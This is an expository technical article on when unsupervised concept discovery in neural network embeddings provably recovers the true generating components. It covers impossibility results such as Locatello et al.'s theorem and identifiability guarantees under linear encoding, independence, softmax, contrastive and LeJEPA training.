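# When unsupervised concept discovery provably recovers the true components of the data

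## Concept directions, true components and what it means to recover them

The earlier layers of an image classifier turn the pixels of a picture into a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand long, and the last layers compute a label from that list. The list is the picture's embedding, and the part of the network that produces it is the encoder. Training sets these numbers to whatever helps with the task, so nobody decides in advance what they stand for. Post-hoc concept discovery looks for meaning in them after training, without changing the network. It takes the embeddings of many images and searches for directions along which something recognisable changes, such as colour or the shape of an object. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, give these methods a common form in which one map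 turns an embedding into concept values and a second map rebuilds the embedding from those values.

A direction can look meaningful without matching any factor that varied separately when the data was generated. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed a minimum standard in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* If a known number of factors generated the images, a trustworthy method should provably recover those factors. If a method fails when the factors are known, there is no reason to trust it when they are unknown.

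### Why search without labels

A concept direction is easier to find with labelled examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect pictures of a concept, such as striped things, and a set of random pictures. They train a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of the two sets, and call the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector. Some of their experiments needed only about 30 images from a search engine. The method still requires a person to choose the concept first, and Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) objected in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that people may not choose the right ones. Their method, ACE, cuts the images of one class into segments, embeds each segment and treats clusters of similar segments as concepts. According to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis*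 (2022), the cluster centres then serve as concept activation vectors. For the class "basketball", ACE ranked the players' jerseys above the ball, and Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked.

ConceptSHAP (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019, *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*) looks for a set of concepts whose values are enough to reproduce the model's predictions. It then uses a score from game theory to divide credit for those predictions among the concepts.

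Neither method comes with a proof that it finds the factors behind the data, and the tests that support them don't check whether it does. In one of ACE's tests, people picked the odd image out of six correctly 99 per cent of the time with ACE's concepts and 97 per cent with hand-labelled ones, so the clusters are coherent. But a cluster of dark scenes with an orange glow would also be coherent, even though it blends two factors. Completeness doesn't show that a method has found the factors either, because if a set of concept values is enough to reproduce the predictions, so is any invertible mixture of those values.

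When the concept is known in advance, training on labels works better. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compared classifiers trained on labels with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn directions by reconstructing each embedding from a few of them, and found that the classifiers did better, generally by a substantial margin. The case for unlabelled discovery therefore rests on concepts nobody thought to label, for which there are no known answers to check the results against.

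Leemann and colleagues use a real misclassification to show why recovering the true components matters. A ResNet50, a standard image classifier available pretrained in the PyTorch library, mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. An explanation that properly separates the concepts attributes the mistake to darkness. Most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have a dark background, and the network had learned that correlation. If the discovered direction instead blended darkness with the colour of the lamp, a developer might conclude that the network confuses orange lights with candle flames and add more pictures of orange lights to the training set, which would not fix the problem.

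The raw explanation behind this example nearly caused that error. Leemann and colleagues had used single neurons as concepts and attached word descriptions to them. The most active neuron had the description "candles, burning, flame, fire, fires", but it responded to very dark images. They renamed it "darkness" for the published illustration.

### The formal problem

An image's components, z₁ to z_K, are the factors that generated it, such as an object's size, colour and position. They may depend on one another, as height and weight do. An unknown process g turns them into an image x = g(z), which has many more pixel values than components. The encoder f turns the image into an embedding e = f(x), which has exactly K numbers in the basic version of the problem. A discovery method has access to the encoder and a collection of images, but not to z or g. It returns a K × K matrix M whose rows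 are the discovered directions, and the product Me lists the concept values for an image.

For directions to be the right thing to search for, the embedding must contain the components linearly:

e = Dz

Here the mixing matrix D has full rank, so the encoder has not lost or merged any component. Assuming that the equation is linear is restrictive. If a network stores an object's size along a curve, no single direction represents size everywhere, though Leemann and colleagues point out that a local explanation needs the equation to hold only around the image being explained. Theory supports the assumption in some settings. For example, *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves it for supervised networks with enough dimensions.

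A method recovers the components if its matrix satisfies, for every possible z,

Me = PSz

The matrix S multiplies each component by its own non-zero constant, and P reorders the components. Each concept value therefore equals one component times a constant, and each component appears in exactly one concept value.

We don't require Me = z because the data can't determine the order or scale of the components. If we measure size in metres instead of centimetres, list colour before size, and adjust g and D to compensate, every image and every embedding stays the same. In symbols, the components PSz with the mixing matrix D(PS)⁻¹ produce the same embeddings as z with D. We can fix the unit by convention, giving every component variance one, but this still leaves the sign undetermined. The ambiguity is harmless, since a person who inspects the images can see which concept value tracks size and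 whether it rises or falls as size increases.

The same substitution works for any invertible matrix in place of PS, including matrices that blend size with colour, so recovery fails without further assumptions. An assumption such as statistical independence of the components can exclude the blends, but it cannot fix the components' order or units, because independent components stay independent when they are reordered or rescaled.

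*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats ground-truth variables as formal reference points that specify which distinctions an interpreter could recover from the available variation and assumptions. On this reading, a theorem identifies a class of equivalent descriptions but does not establish that any one of them is the correct list of the concepts in the world. This leaves the mathematics unchanged, but it changes how much one can infer from a successful recovery on photographs, which have no specified ground-truth z.

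### Two directions for every component

A case with two components makes the notation concrete. Let

D = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

so that e₁ = z₁ + z₂ and e₂ = z₂. An image with z = (3, 2) has the embedding (5, 2). The matrix that undoes the mixing is the inverse of D:

M = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]

The first row of M gives 5 − 2 = 3 and the second gives 2, so Me returns both components. A matrix with rows (0, 2) and (−1, 1) would work equally well. It returns (4, −3), which is twice the second component, followed by the first with its sign reversed.

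The component z₁ has two directions associated with it, one for encoding and one for read-out. If z₁ alone rises from 3 to 4, the embedding moves from (5, 2) to (6, 2), along (1, 0). This is the encoding direction of z₁, the first column of D. The read-out direction is (1, −1), the first row of M, and its inner product with the embedding gives the value of z₁. The two directions are 45 degrees apart because z₂ also adds to e₁, and the −1 cancels that contribution. In general, a component's read-out direction must be perpendicular to the encoding directions of all the other components. If the network encoded z₂ along a different direction, the read-out direction of z₁ could therefore change even though its encoding direction stayed the same. The two directions line up for every component only when the columns of D are perpendicular to one another.

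People have long mistaken the weights that extract a signal for a map of where the signal is. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from brain recordings. One sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, a second picks up only the heartbeat, and subtracting the second from the first isolates the brain signal. Both sensors get weights of equal size, so a reader who treats the weights as a map will wrongly place the brain signal at the second sensor too. In another of the paper's examples, the best possible classifier puts twice as much weight on the uninformative channel as on the informative one. When the weight matrix M is square, the columns of its inverse show how strongly each signal appears at each sensor.

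Concept activation vectors have the same problem, because a classifier's weight vector is a read-out direction. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on three image collections in which they controlled the concepts, such as a timestamp added to some pictures of skin lesions. They compared the embeddings of each image with and without the concept to see how the concept changed them. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the classifier's weight vector matched that change less closely than a vector computed from the covariance between the embedding and the concept label. The classifier was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, which is the task it was trained on.

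The covariance method can also give the wrong encoding direction when components are correlated. In the small example, if z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated with variance one, the covariance of the embedding with z₁ is (1, 0), the correct direction. If their correlation is 0.5, the covariance becomes (1.5, 0.5), which includes part of z₂'s encoding direction.

The mistake matters most when someone intervenes on the network. Suppose an experimenter wants to raise z₁ and pushes the embedding (5, 2) along the read-out direction to (6, 1). The new point has components (5, 1), so z₁ has risen by two, but z₂ has also fallen by one. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) therefore learn the directions in pairs. They use the read-out direction to find where in an image a concept occurs, and the encoding direction to test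 how the prediction responds when the amount of the concept changes.

### Identifiability, estimation and agreement between runs

Components are identifiable if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, leave only one answer up to order and scale. Identifiability is a property of the problem, so one can prove or refute it without running any algorithm. Estimation concerns how close a particular algorithm gets to that answer from limited data, such as ten thousand images, and it depends on noise, sample size and how well the optimisation works. Agreement between runs is a separate property, which one measures by training the same method several times from different random starting points and comparing the results.

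Agreement between runs is the easiest of these to measure, but it is not a substitute for the others. A method that ignores the data and always returns the coordinate axes will agree perfectly across runs. In the example above, it reports (5, 2) for an image whose components are (3, 2), where the 5 is the sum of both components. Repeating the runs would not reveal this error.

If two runs differ by more than the order and scale of the components they find, at most one of them has recovered the true components. This disagreement doesn't prove that the components are unidentifiable, because the sample may be too small or the optimiser may have stopped at a poor solution. Pahde and colleagues note that classifier-based vectors vary with the random seed when there are few examples.

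Kim and colleagues use repetition only to filter out meaningless concept activation vectors. Even a random set of images yields such a vector, so they retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, against fresh random counterexamples, and discard the concept unless its scores are consistent. A vector that blends the same two components every time would still pass this test.

Many current methods, including sparse autoencoders, have trouble even with consistency. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) argues that existing approaches often do not reliably recover one canonical set of features, so the same intervention on a "concept" changes different things inside the network depending on which extraction is used. It proposes developing methods with uniqueness guarantees.

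### Present in the embedding, unused in the decision

The equation Me = PSz relates the components of the data to the embedding, but it does not include the layers that turn the embedding into a decision. Suppose that in the two-component example the network's output is e₂, which equals z₂. M still recovers z₁ perfectly, even though z₁ has no effect on the output.

Language model researchers encountered this problem early with probes, which are small models trained to predict some property from an embedding. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties that their main task does not require. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) concludes more generally that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. A recovery theorem is a much stronger result than a successful probe, but it does not show that the model uses the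 recovered components either.

Finding out whether the network uses a concept requires examining the rest of the network. Kim and colleagues take the derivative of the output along the concept activation vector, and score a concept by the share of a class's images for which the derivative is positive. This score also depends on the choice of direction. For the output e₂, the derivative along the encoding direction (1, 0) is zero, which is correct. Along the read-out direction (1, −1) it is negative for every image, so the test would wrongly indicate that z₁ consistently counts against the class, and retraining the classifier 500 times would give the same result.

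Removing concepts is a more direct check. When Ghorbani and colleagues deleted the five concepts that ACE ranked highest, the network misclassified more than 80 per cent of the images it had previously got right. In the traffic-light case, the evidence comes from the network's last layer, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight for each class. The "darkness" neuron had an activity of 1.92 and weights of 0.24 for jack-o'-lantern and 0.15 for traffic light, so it added about 0.46 to the score for jack-o'-lantern, the wrong answer, and 0.29 to the score for traffic light, the right one.

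## Why recovery is impossible without further assumptions

### Blends that fit a linear encoding

Under a linear encoding, as noted earlier, any invertible K × K matrix A can blend the components without changing the embeddings:

e = Dz = (DA⁻¹)(Az)

Collecting more images therefore can't favour z over Az.

Suppose the images show rectangles, z₁ is the width and z₂ the height. With the mixing matrix D = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] from the earlier example, a rectangle 3 wide and 2 high has the embedding (5, 2). Now let

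A = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

Then Az = (5, 1), which is the sum and the difference of width and height. The matrix DA⁻¹ = [[1, 0], [0.5, −0.5]] turns (5, 1) into the same embedding, (5, 2). The first account describes a rectangle by its width and height, and the second describes it by its overall size and elongation. Either could seem natural, and the embeddings don't show which pair varied separately when someone generated the images.

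Most choices of A cause this problem. With ten components, A has 100 free entries, and only ten of them are needed to rescale each component separately.

Assuming that the components are independent can rule out some alternatives. If a rectangle's width and height vary independently and uniformly over the same range, their sum (size) and difference (elongation) are not independent, because a rectangle with the largest possible sum must have a difference of zero. A method that requires independent concept values would therefore reject size and elongation. Whether independence is enough in general depends on how freely the components may combine to form the data.

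### Independent components with a nonlinear generator

Independence is not enough once the generating process g may be nonlinear, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their Theorem 1 covers any K ≥ 2 independent components that have a probability density. For such components there are infinitely many one-to-one maps T, from the set of possible values of z onto itself, with two properties:

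- T(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, so its entries are also independent.
- Almost everywhere, every entry of the Jacobian of T is non-zero, so a small change in any one component changes every entry of T(z).

The construction goes through the Gaussian distribution because a standard Gaussian cloud of points looks the same after any rotation. A uniform square doesn't. Turned by 45 degrees it becomes a diamond, in which the range of one coordinate depends on the value of the other. The map T avoids this problem in four steps:

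1. Replace each component by its rank, meaning the probability that the component takes a value no larger than the one observed. Ranks are uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each rank by the value that has the same rank in a standard Gaussian distribution.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix R (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, one coordinate at a time.

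Steps 1, 2 and 4 treat each coordinate separately. Step 3 mixes them by making each new coordinate a weighted sum of all the old ones. The new coordinates have covariance RRᵀ = I, so they are uncorrelated, and because they are jointly Gaussian, they are also independent. To get infinitely many maps, Locatello and colleagues use the matrices R = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector whose first entry is √α and whose other entries are equal. Each α between 0 and 0.5 gives a different R.

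For two components that are already uniform between 0 and 1, step 1 changes nothing. The table shows the remaining steps, with a rotation of 45 degrees, for two images that differ only in z₁.

| Stage | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| True components | (0.5, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.9) |
| Gaussian values | (0, 1.28) | (0.84, 1.28) |
| After the rotation | (−0.91, 0.91) | (−0.31, 1.50) |
| Back to uniform values | (0.18, 0.82) | (0.38, 0.93) |

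Raising z₁ alone changed both new values. But over the whole data set, the new pair fills the unit square as evenly as the old pair did, and its coordinates are independent.

The theorem rules out recovery because each T gives a second way to generate the same images. Let z′ = T(z), and let g′(z′) = g(T⁻¹(z′)) be a second generating process. Drawing z′ from the original distribution of z and applying g′ produces the same images with the same frequencies. An unsupervised method will therefore return the same representation whichever process generated them. If each coordinate of that representation tracks one entry of z, the representation must mix the entries of z′, so the method fails for at least one of the two processes.

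Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even unlimited data would not make recovery possible without further assumptions, although it is enough for some supervised methods to converge on the right answer. The proof covers only independent components, but its authors expect a similar result for dependent ones.

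### An older result about mixed signals

Researchers who try to separate mixed signals had known of the problem for two decades. They study it as nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), the search for a transformation that turns observed signals into independent ones. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. They also showed how to construct families of solutions, and noted that the solutions differ in more than the trivial ways familiar from the linear case.

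One such construction needs only two observed variables, x₁ and x₂, which may be strongly dependent. The rank of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁ is always independent of x₁. If x₁ is a person's height and x₂ their weight, this rank is the person's weight percentile among people of that height. Percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100 in every height group, so they carry no information about height. Height and this percentile are therefore independent components that explain the data completely. But so are weight and the height percentile among people of the same weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd, since any observed variable could count as a component if independence were the only criterion. In a collection of images, that includes the brightness of a single pixel.

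The shape of the distributions doesn't help identify the components either. Applying a nonlinear function to a single component can give it any continuous distribution, so a component that is Gaussian in one solution can be uniform in another.

Locatello and colleagues cite this earlier work and say their own contribution is to construct explicitly a second set of components that is completely entangled with the first. In the height and weight example, one of the observed variables remains unchanged as a component. Their map T instead mixes every component with every other while leaving the distribution unchanged, so even someone who knew the exact distribution of the true components could not use it to detect the mixing.

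### A test on more than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the methods of the time recovered components in practice. These methods were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a short code, adds random noise and rebuilds the image from the noisy code. Training balances the accuracy of the rebuilt image against a penalty that keeps the codes close to independent standard Gaussian variables. The variants change this penalty. For example, β-VAE gives it more weight, while FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a term that directly penalizes statistical dependence between the code's coordinates.

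The study trained six of these methods on seven collections of images, such as pictures of simple shapes and of cars, whose components were known. All the methods used the same network architecture and a code of ten numbers. With six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting, this produced more than 12,000 models. Six measures then scored how well each coordinate of a code tracked a single component.

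The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in these scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed. In many cases the seed made a run with a poor setting score higher than a run with a good one.

A user can't pick out the lucky runs by their scores, because computing the scores requires the true components. Locatello and colleagues tested measures that don't require them, such as the reconstruction error and the training objective, and found no clear relation to the scores. They also tried reusing settings that had scored well. With a new seed but the same data set and measure, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different data set, and to 54.9 per cent when the measure changed as well, which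 is not much better than chance.

These numbers match the theorem only loosely. Optimisation that stops at poor solutions would also make the results depend on the seed, and the codes didn't fully meet the theorem's conditions. A stronger penalty generally made the noisy codes less correlated, but it made the average codes, which people use as the representation, more correlated for every method examined except one. The failure of the substitute scores fits the theorem better, because a training objective that depends only on the fit to the images and the distribution of the codes has the same value for z and T(z).

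*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), the extended study, covered more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and came to the same conclusions. It also found that the measures don't always identify the same representations as disentangled. The commentary mentions a proposal for choosing models without labels by favouring those that give similar results across runs, but the earlier coordinate axes example showed that different runs can produce the same wrong answer.

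These 2019 results all come from small networks trained from scratch on mostly synthetic images, so the percentages don't apply to today's large encoders. However, *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* reports that sparse autoencoders also depend on the seed.

### Structure that the theorem leaves out

The theorem shows that no method works for every possible generating process. It leaves open whether a method works for the processes that produce real images, which have structure that the blended alternatives may lack. Because the map T bends the space of components, g′ will often be more complicated than g, so a method that favors simple functions might correctly choose g. Zhang and Chan (2008) made such a preference explicit in *Minimal Nonlinear Distortion Principle for Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*. Among all solutions with independent components, their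 method favors the one whose mixing function is closest to linear.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that recovery needs an inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and that this bias must suit the data. For example, a method that prefers nearly linear mixing will always produce an answer, but the answer is correct only if the true mixing is closer to linear than the alternatives that fit the data equally well.

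The coordinates of a VAE's code sometimes line up well with the true components, even though the VAE's penalty compares the codes with a standard Gaussian distribution, which has no preferred axes. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces this unintended effect to a simplification in the encoder, which sets a separate noise level for each coordinate of the code but cannot correlate the noise between coordinates. The paper proves that this simplification, combined with the noise, pushes the decoder (the half of the network that rebuilds the image) towards local orthogonality, meaning that small changes to different coordinates of the code alter the image in perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by perpendicular directions of decreasing variance, chooses its axes in a similar way.

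A simplified calculation shows how noise can select axes. Let J₁ to J_K be the columns of the decoder's Jacobian, so that the length |J_i| measures how strongly coordinate i affects the image. Noise with variance s_i² in that coordinate adds about s_i²|J_i|² to the reconstruction error. The penalty pulls the other way and rewards noise in proportion to log s_i². The best compromise makes s_i² proportional to 1/|J_i|², and the cost that remains grows with the product of the lengths,

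|J₁| × |J₂| × … × |J_K|

Rotating the code changes this product of column lengths, which is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. Suppose two coordinates affect the image in perpendicular directions, one four times as strongly as the other. The product is then 4 × 1 = 4. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives each column length √8.5 and raises the product to 8.5, so training favours the original axes.

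The preference disappears if both coordinates affect the image equally strongly, because the product is then 1 at every angle. It is misleading if the true components don't act in perpendicular directions. For example, if the decoder is D = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and the components have mean zero and variance one, the decoder's columns have lengths 1 and √2, and their product is about 1.41. Rotating the code to the coordinates 0.53z₁ + 0.85z₂ and 0.85z₁ − 0.53z₂ lowers the product to 1. Training would therefore favour a code that blends the two components over one that separates them.

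Even where this preference favors the true components, it may be too weak to rely on. Every method in the study by Locatello and colleagues used an encoder with separate noise levels, so all 12,000 models had the preference that Rolínek and colleagues describe. The models' results still depended heavily on the random seed.

Guarantees may still be possible for restricted kinds of data, since one can state the data's structure as an assumption and try to prove recovery from it. But the original argument for these methods still fails, because enforcing independence between the coordinates of a code is not enough to find the components. A user also can't confirm the structural assumption by checking that the model fits, since a model with the wrong components would fit just as well.

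The prospects for recovery are somewhat better in post-hoc concept discovery. An image classifier learned from labels, which the theorem assumes are absent, and its training may have produced an embedding of the form e = Dz. If so, the map T no longer prevents recovery. Since e = D T⁻¹(z′), the embedding is a nonlinear function of the blended components z′, so the assumption of linear encoding rules them out, though the linear blends Az are still possible.

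### Counting the transformations that survive

Each assumption so far has excluded some false solutions and let others through. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* turns this into a general method of proof, called the intersection theorem, which extends a 2023 result by Quanhan Xi and Benjamin Bloem-Reddy. It separates the assumptions into two groups, those about the distribution of the components and those about the mixing function that writes them into the embedding. For each group we list the transformations of the components that the assumptions permit:

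- A transformation is on the distribution list if it can turn one permitted distribution into another. If we assume independence, for example, the components must be able to stay independent after the transformation.
- A transformation is on the mixing list if we can absorb it into the mixing function and still have a permitted function. For linear mixing, this means that DA⁻¹ must be a valid mixing matrix whenever D is.

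The remaining ambiguity consists of the transformations that appear on both lists. If these only reorder and rescale the components, the assumptions identify the components in the sense we need.

Any two explanations that produce the same distribution of embeddings must differ by a transformation that is on both lists. This transformation takes component values from the first explanation, computes their embedding, and returns the component values that the second explanation assigns to that embedding. It turns the first explanation's component distribution into the second's, and both distributions are permitted, so the transformation is on the distribution list. It also converts one permitted mixing function into the other, so it is on the mixing list.

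For the look-up to work, different component values must give different embeddings, and the mixing function must be continuous. The theorem also requires the permitted distributions to cover the whole space of component values and to assign probability zero to the same sets of values. It still holds with some noise in the embedding, such as Gaussian noise with a known covariance.

In Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues, the two lists overlap too much for recovery. If the mixing function may be any continuous one-to-one function, the mixing list excludes almost no maps. The distribution list for independence also contains the maps T, so these maps are on both lists.

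If we assume only that e = Dz with D invertible, the mixing list contains exactly the invertible matrices, because applying one invertible linear map and then the inverse of another gives an invertible linear map. The distribution list excludes nothing, so every blend Az with A invertible remains possible, including the one that replaces width and height with size and elongation.

**Independence and unit variance.** Next, require the components to be independent and fix their units so that each has variance one. Their covariance matrix is then the identity, and it must still be the identity after the transformation. A matrix A changes the covariance from I to A I Aᵀ, so we need

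AAᵀ = I

This is the definition of an orthogonal matrix, so only rotations and reflections remain possible. For ten components, the number of free parameters drops from 100 to 45.

If the components are Gaussian, no further argument can rule out rotations, because rotating a standard Gaussian distribution leaves it unchanged. For example, rotating standardised width and height, z₁ and z₂, by 45 degrees gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are again independent Gaussian variables with variance one. These correspond to size and elongation, so the data cannot show which pair is the true one. Statisticians have long known from factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors, that the data cannot determine the rotation of Gaussian factors (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*).

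**Non-Gaussian components.** The final assumption is that at most one component is Gaussian. A rotation that blends two non-Gaussian components makes them dependent, as a later section on independence proves. This assumption therefore removes all such rotations from the distribution list. The remaining matrices can only reorder the components and reverse their signs. With two components, there are eight such matrices. The paper lists only reordering, but sign changes also satisfy the assumptions, because −z₁ has the same variance as z₁, is just as independent of z₂, and is Gaussian only if z₁ is.

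The assumptions of independence and unit variance allow the rotations only because they also allow Gaussian components. If the components of a particular data set are non-Gaussian, rotating them breaks their independence, whether or not anyone has assumed non-Gaussianity. The theorem has one version for whole classes of models and another for single models. Under the single-model version, these components would be identified.

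The same method yields a guarantee for sparse components, in which a condition on the columns of the mixing matrix replaces independence. But this guarantee holds only if the assumptions permit the true distribution and the true mixing function, and *A Unifying Framework* leaves open what happens when they do not. In the rectangle data, for example, the true components, width and height, are correlated if tall rectangles also tend to be wide. A method that requires uncorrelated concept values then cannot return both, even if the encoding is linear and neither component is Gaussian.

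## When a trained network encodes components linearly

Nothing in a network's design guarantees e = Dz, so if the equation holds, training must have produced it. The equation requires the network's embedding to be a linear function of the true components. A similar-sounding claim, that two networks trained on the same task have embeddings that differ only by a linear map, doesn't imply this. For example, if two networks both store the cube of an object's size, a linear map may turn one embedding into the other exactly, yet neither embedding is linear in size.

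### Why two networks agree

Many networks end with the same kind of layer. It holds a vector w_y for each possible answer y, such as a class or the next word, and uses the softmax function to turn inner products into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(w_y · e) / (sum of exp(w_j · e) over all answers j)

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show that this form forces linear agreement. Suppose a second network, with embedding e′ and answer vectors w′_y, gives the same probabilities for every input. Pick two answers a and b, and divide p(a | x) by p(b | x). The sum cancels, and taking logarithms leaves a difference of inner products, which must be equal in the two networks:

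(w_a − w_b) · e = (w′_a − w′_b) · e′

If the embeddings have d entries, choose d pairs of answers and stack the differences as the rows of two matrices, L and L′:

Le = L′e′

When both matrices are invertible, e = L⁻¹L′e′. The matrices contain only answer vectors, so the same linear map connects the two embeddings for every input.

The assumption that d suitable pairs exist is called the diversity condition, and it requires at least d + 1 answers. The smallest GPT-2 language model has about 50,000 possible next tokens and an embedding of 768 numbers, so it has far more than the 769 answers required. The image classifier ResNet50 has 1,000 classes and an embedding of 2,048 numbers, so it can't meet the condition.

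*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to networks that fail the condition, and to pairs of networks whose embeddings differ in size. The probabilities depend only on the embedding's projection onto the span of the differences between answer vectors. Two networks with the same probabilities must agree on that projection up to a linear map, but can differ in any way on the rest of the embedding. In ResNet50, the differences between class vectors span at most 999 of the 2,048 dimensions, so the theorem constrains fewer than half of them.

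Marconato and colleagues use this to explain why so many language models share linear patterns, such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Under suitable conditions, either all networks with the same next-word probabilities have such a pattern or none does, but the theorem doesn't establish which.

Both results assume identical probabilities, which real training never quite produces. In experiments by Roeder and colleagues, separately trained networks came closer to linear agreement with more data, larger networks and longer training.

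### From agreement to the true components

The true components z don't appear anywhere in this derivation. To bring them in, we have to assume something about how they determine the answers. Suppose the correct probabilities themselves have the softmax form, with d = K and some vector v_y for each answer:

p(y | x) = exp(v_y · z) / (sum of exp(v_j · z) over all answers j)

Then z is the embedding of a perfect network, and substituting it for e′ in the derivation gives e = Dz with D = L⁻¹L′. The diversity condition now also applies to the vectors v_y, so every component must affect the answers.

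Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, describe a model of the data under which a trained classifier encodes the components linearly. The components of an image form a point z on a sphere, and each class c has a centre v_c on the same sphere. The points for that class are scattered around v_c with density proportional to exp(κ v_c · z), where κ sets how tightly they cluster. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the probability of class c given z proportional to the same expression, which is the softmax form. They first prove their theorem for a method that gives every training image its own label, then treat ordinary classification as a special case. The theorem requires that different components produce different images and that the class centres are numerous and well spread.

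The weak point is the assumption of even scatter. The model uses a single κ for all directions and all classes, but cars vary a lot in colour and hardly at all in their number of wheels. Reizinger and colleagues report linear recovery on simulated data that fit their assumptions and on a standard benchmark of images with known components. On ImageNet photographs, whose true components are unknown, they could only check that linear classifiers can predict annotated proxies for them.

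Labels aren't necessary for a result of this kind. In contrastive learning, a network receives an image, a second view of it (a crop, for example) and many unrelated images, and has to pick out the second view. The usual training objective, InfoNCE, is again a softmax over inner products, this time between embeddings. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, assume that the components are spread uniformly over a sphere, that the second view's components z̃ have density proportional to exp(κ z · z̃), and that different components give different images. The proof has three steps:

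1. With unlimited unrelated images, the objective measures how far the network's implied distribution of second views is from the true one.
2. At the optimum the two distributions match, so the inner product of any two embeddings is proportional to the inner product of their components.
3. A map of the sphere that preserves inner products up to a constant is a rotation or reflection, combined with a rescaling.

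The embedding is then e = cQz, where c is a number and Q is an orthogonal matrix. A rotation can still blend every component with every other. Zimmermann and colleagues removed this rotation in one variant, where the components fill a region such as a box and the objective uses a distance that matches how the components vary between views. If that distance is not Euclidean, rotations change it, and only reordering and sign changes remain.

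In practice the views come from cropping and recolouring, which change some components far more than others. Zimmermann and colleagues found the embedding close to linear even when their assumptions were badly wrong. Reizinger and colleagues note that practitioners often discard the last few layers of a contrastive network and use an earlier one, to which the guarantee does not apply.

For language models, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, replace continuous components with discrete concepts, such as the topic or the language of a text. They equate the network's softmax with the true next-word probabilities, take logarithms and subtract one word's equation from another's, as before. The result is approximately

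e ≈ A log p(c | x) + b

Here log p(c | x) is the list of log probabilities of every combination of concept values, given the text so far. Besides diversity, the approximation requires that a context and its next word together nearly determine the concepts, and that the probabilities of the concepts vary little across candidate words.

The embedding is therefore linear in the evidence for a concept, not in the concept itself. Suppose the only concept is whether a text is French, and let p be the probability that it is. As p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) rise from 2.2 to 4.6, although the text was French all along. The list is also very long. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, so A has far more columns than rows and no inverse. A method that looks for K directions in a K-dimensional embedding would need further assumptions to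 recover the list.

### Training towards a Gaussian embedding

Recent self-supervised methods often don't use unrelated images. They pull the embeddings of two views of the same image together, so they need another way to stop the network from giving every image the same embedding. *LeJEPA* (2025) proposes a regulariser for this, SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings towards a standard Gaussian distribution. It projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and penalises each projection that departs from a one-dimensional Gaussian. *LeJEPA* argues that this target minimises the expected error on unknown later tasks.

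Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that the method can also produce a linear encoding. They assume independent standard Gaussian components, which change between views according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) n

where n is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. If the embedding has as many entries as there are components and meets the Gaussian target exactly, the two views are closest when e = Qz, with Q orthogonal, and for no other encoding.

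The proof splits each coordinate of the embedding into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The linear part has correlation ρ between the two views, the quadratic part ρ², and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, a coordinate equal to z₁ has a correlation of 0.9, while the standardised square of z₁ has a correlation of only 0.81. Any nonlinear part therefore increases the distance between the embeddings of the two views, so training removes it. Since the coordinates must also be uncorrelated with variance one, the remaining linear map is orthogonal.

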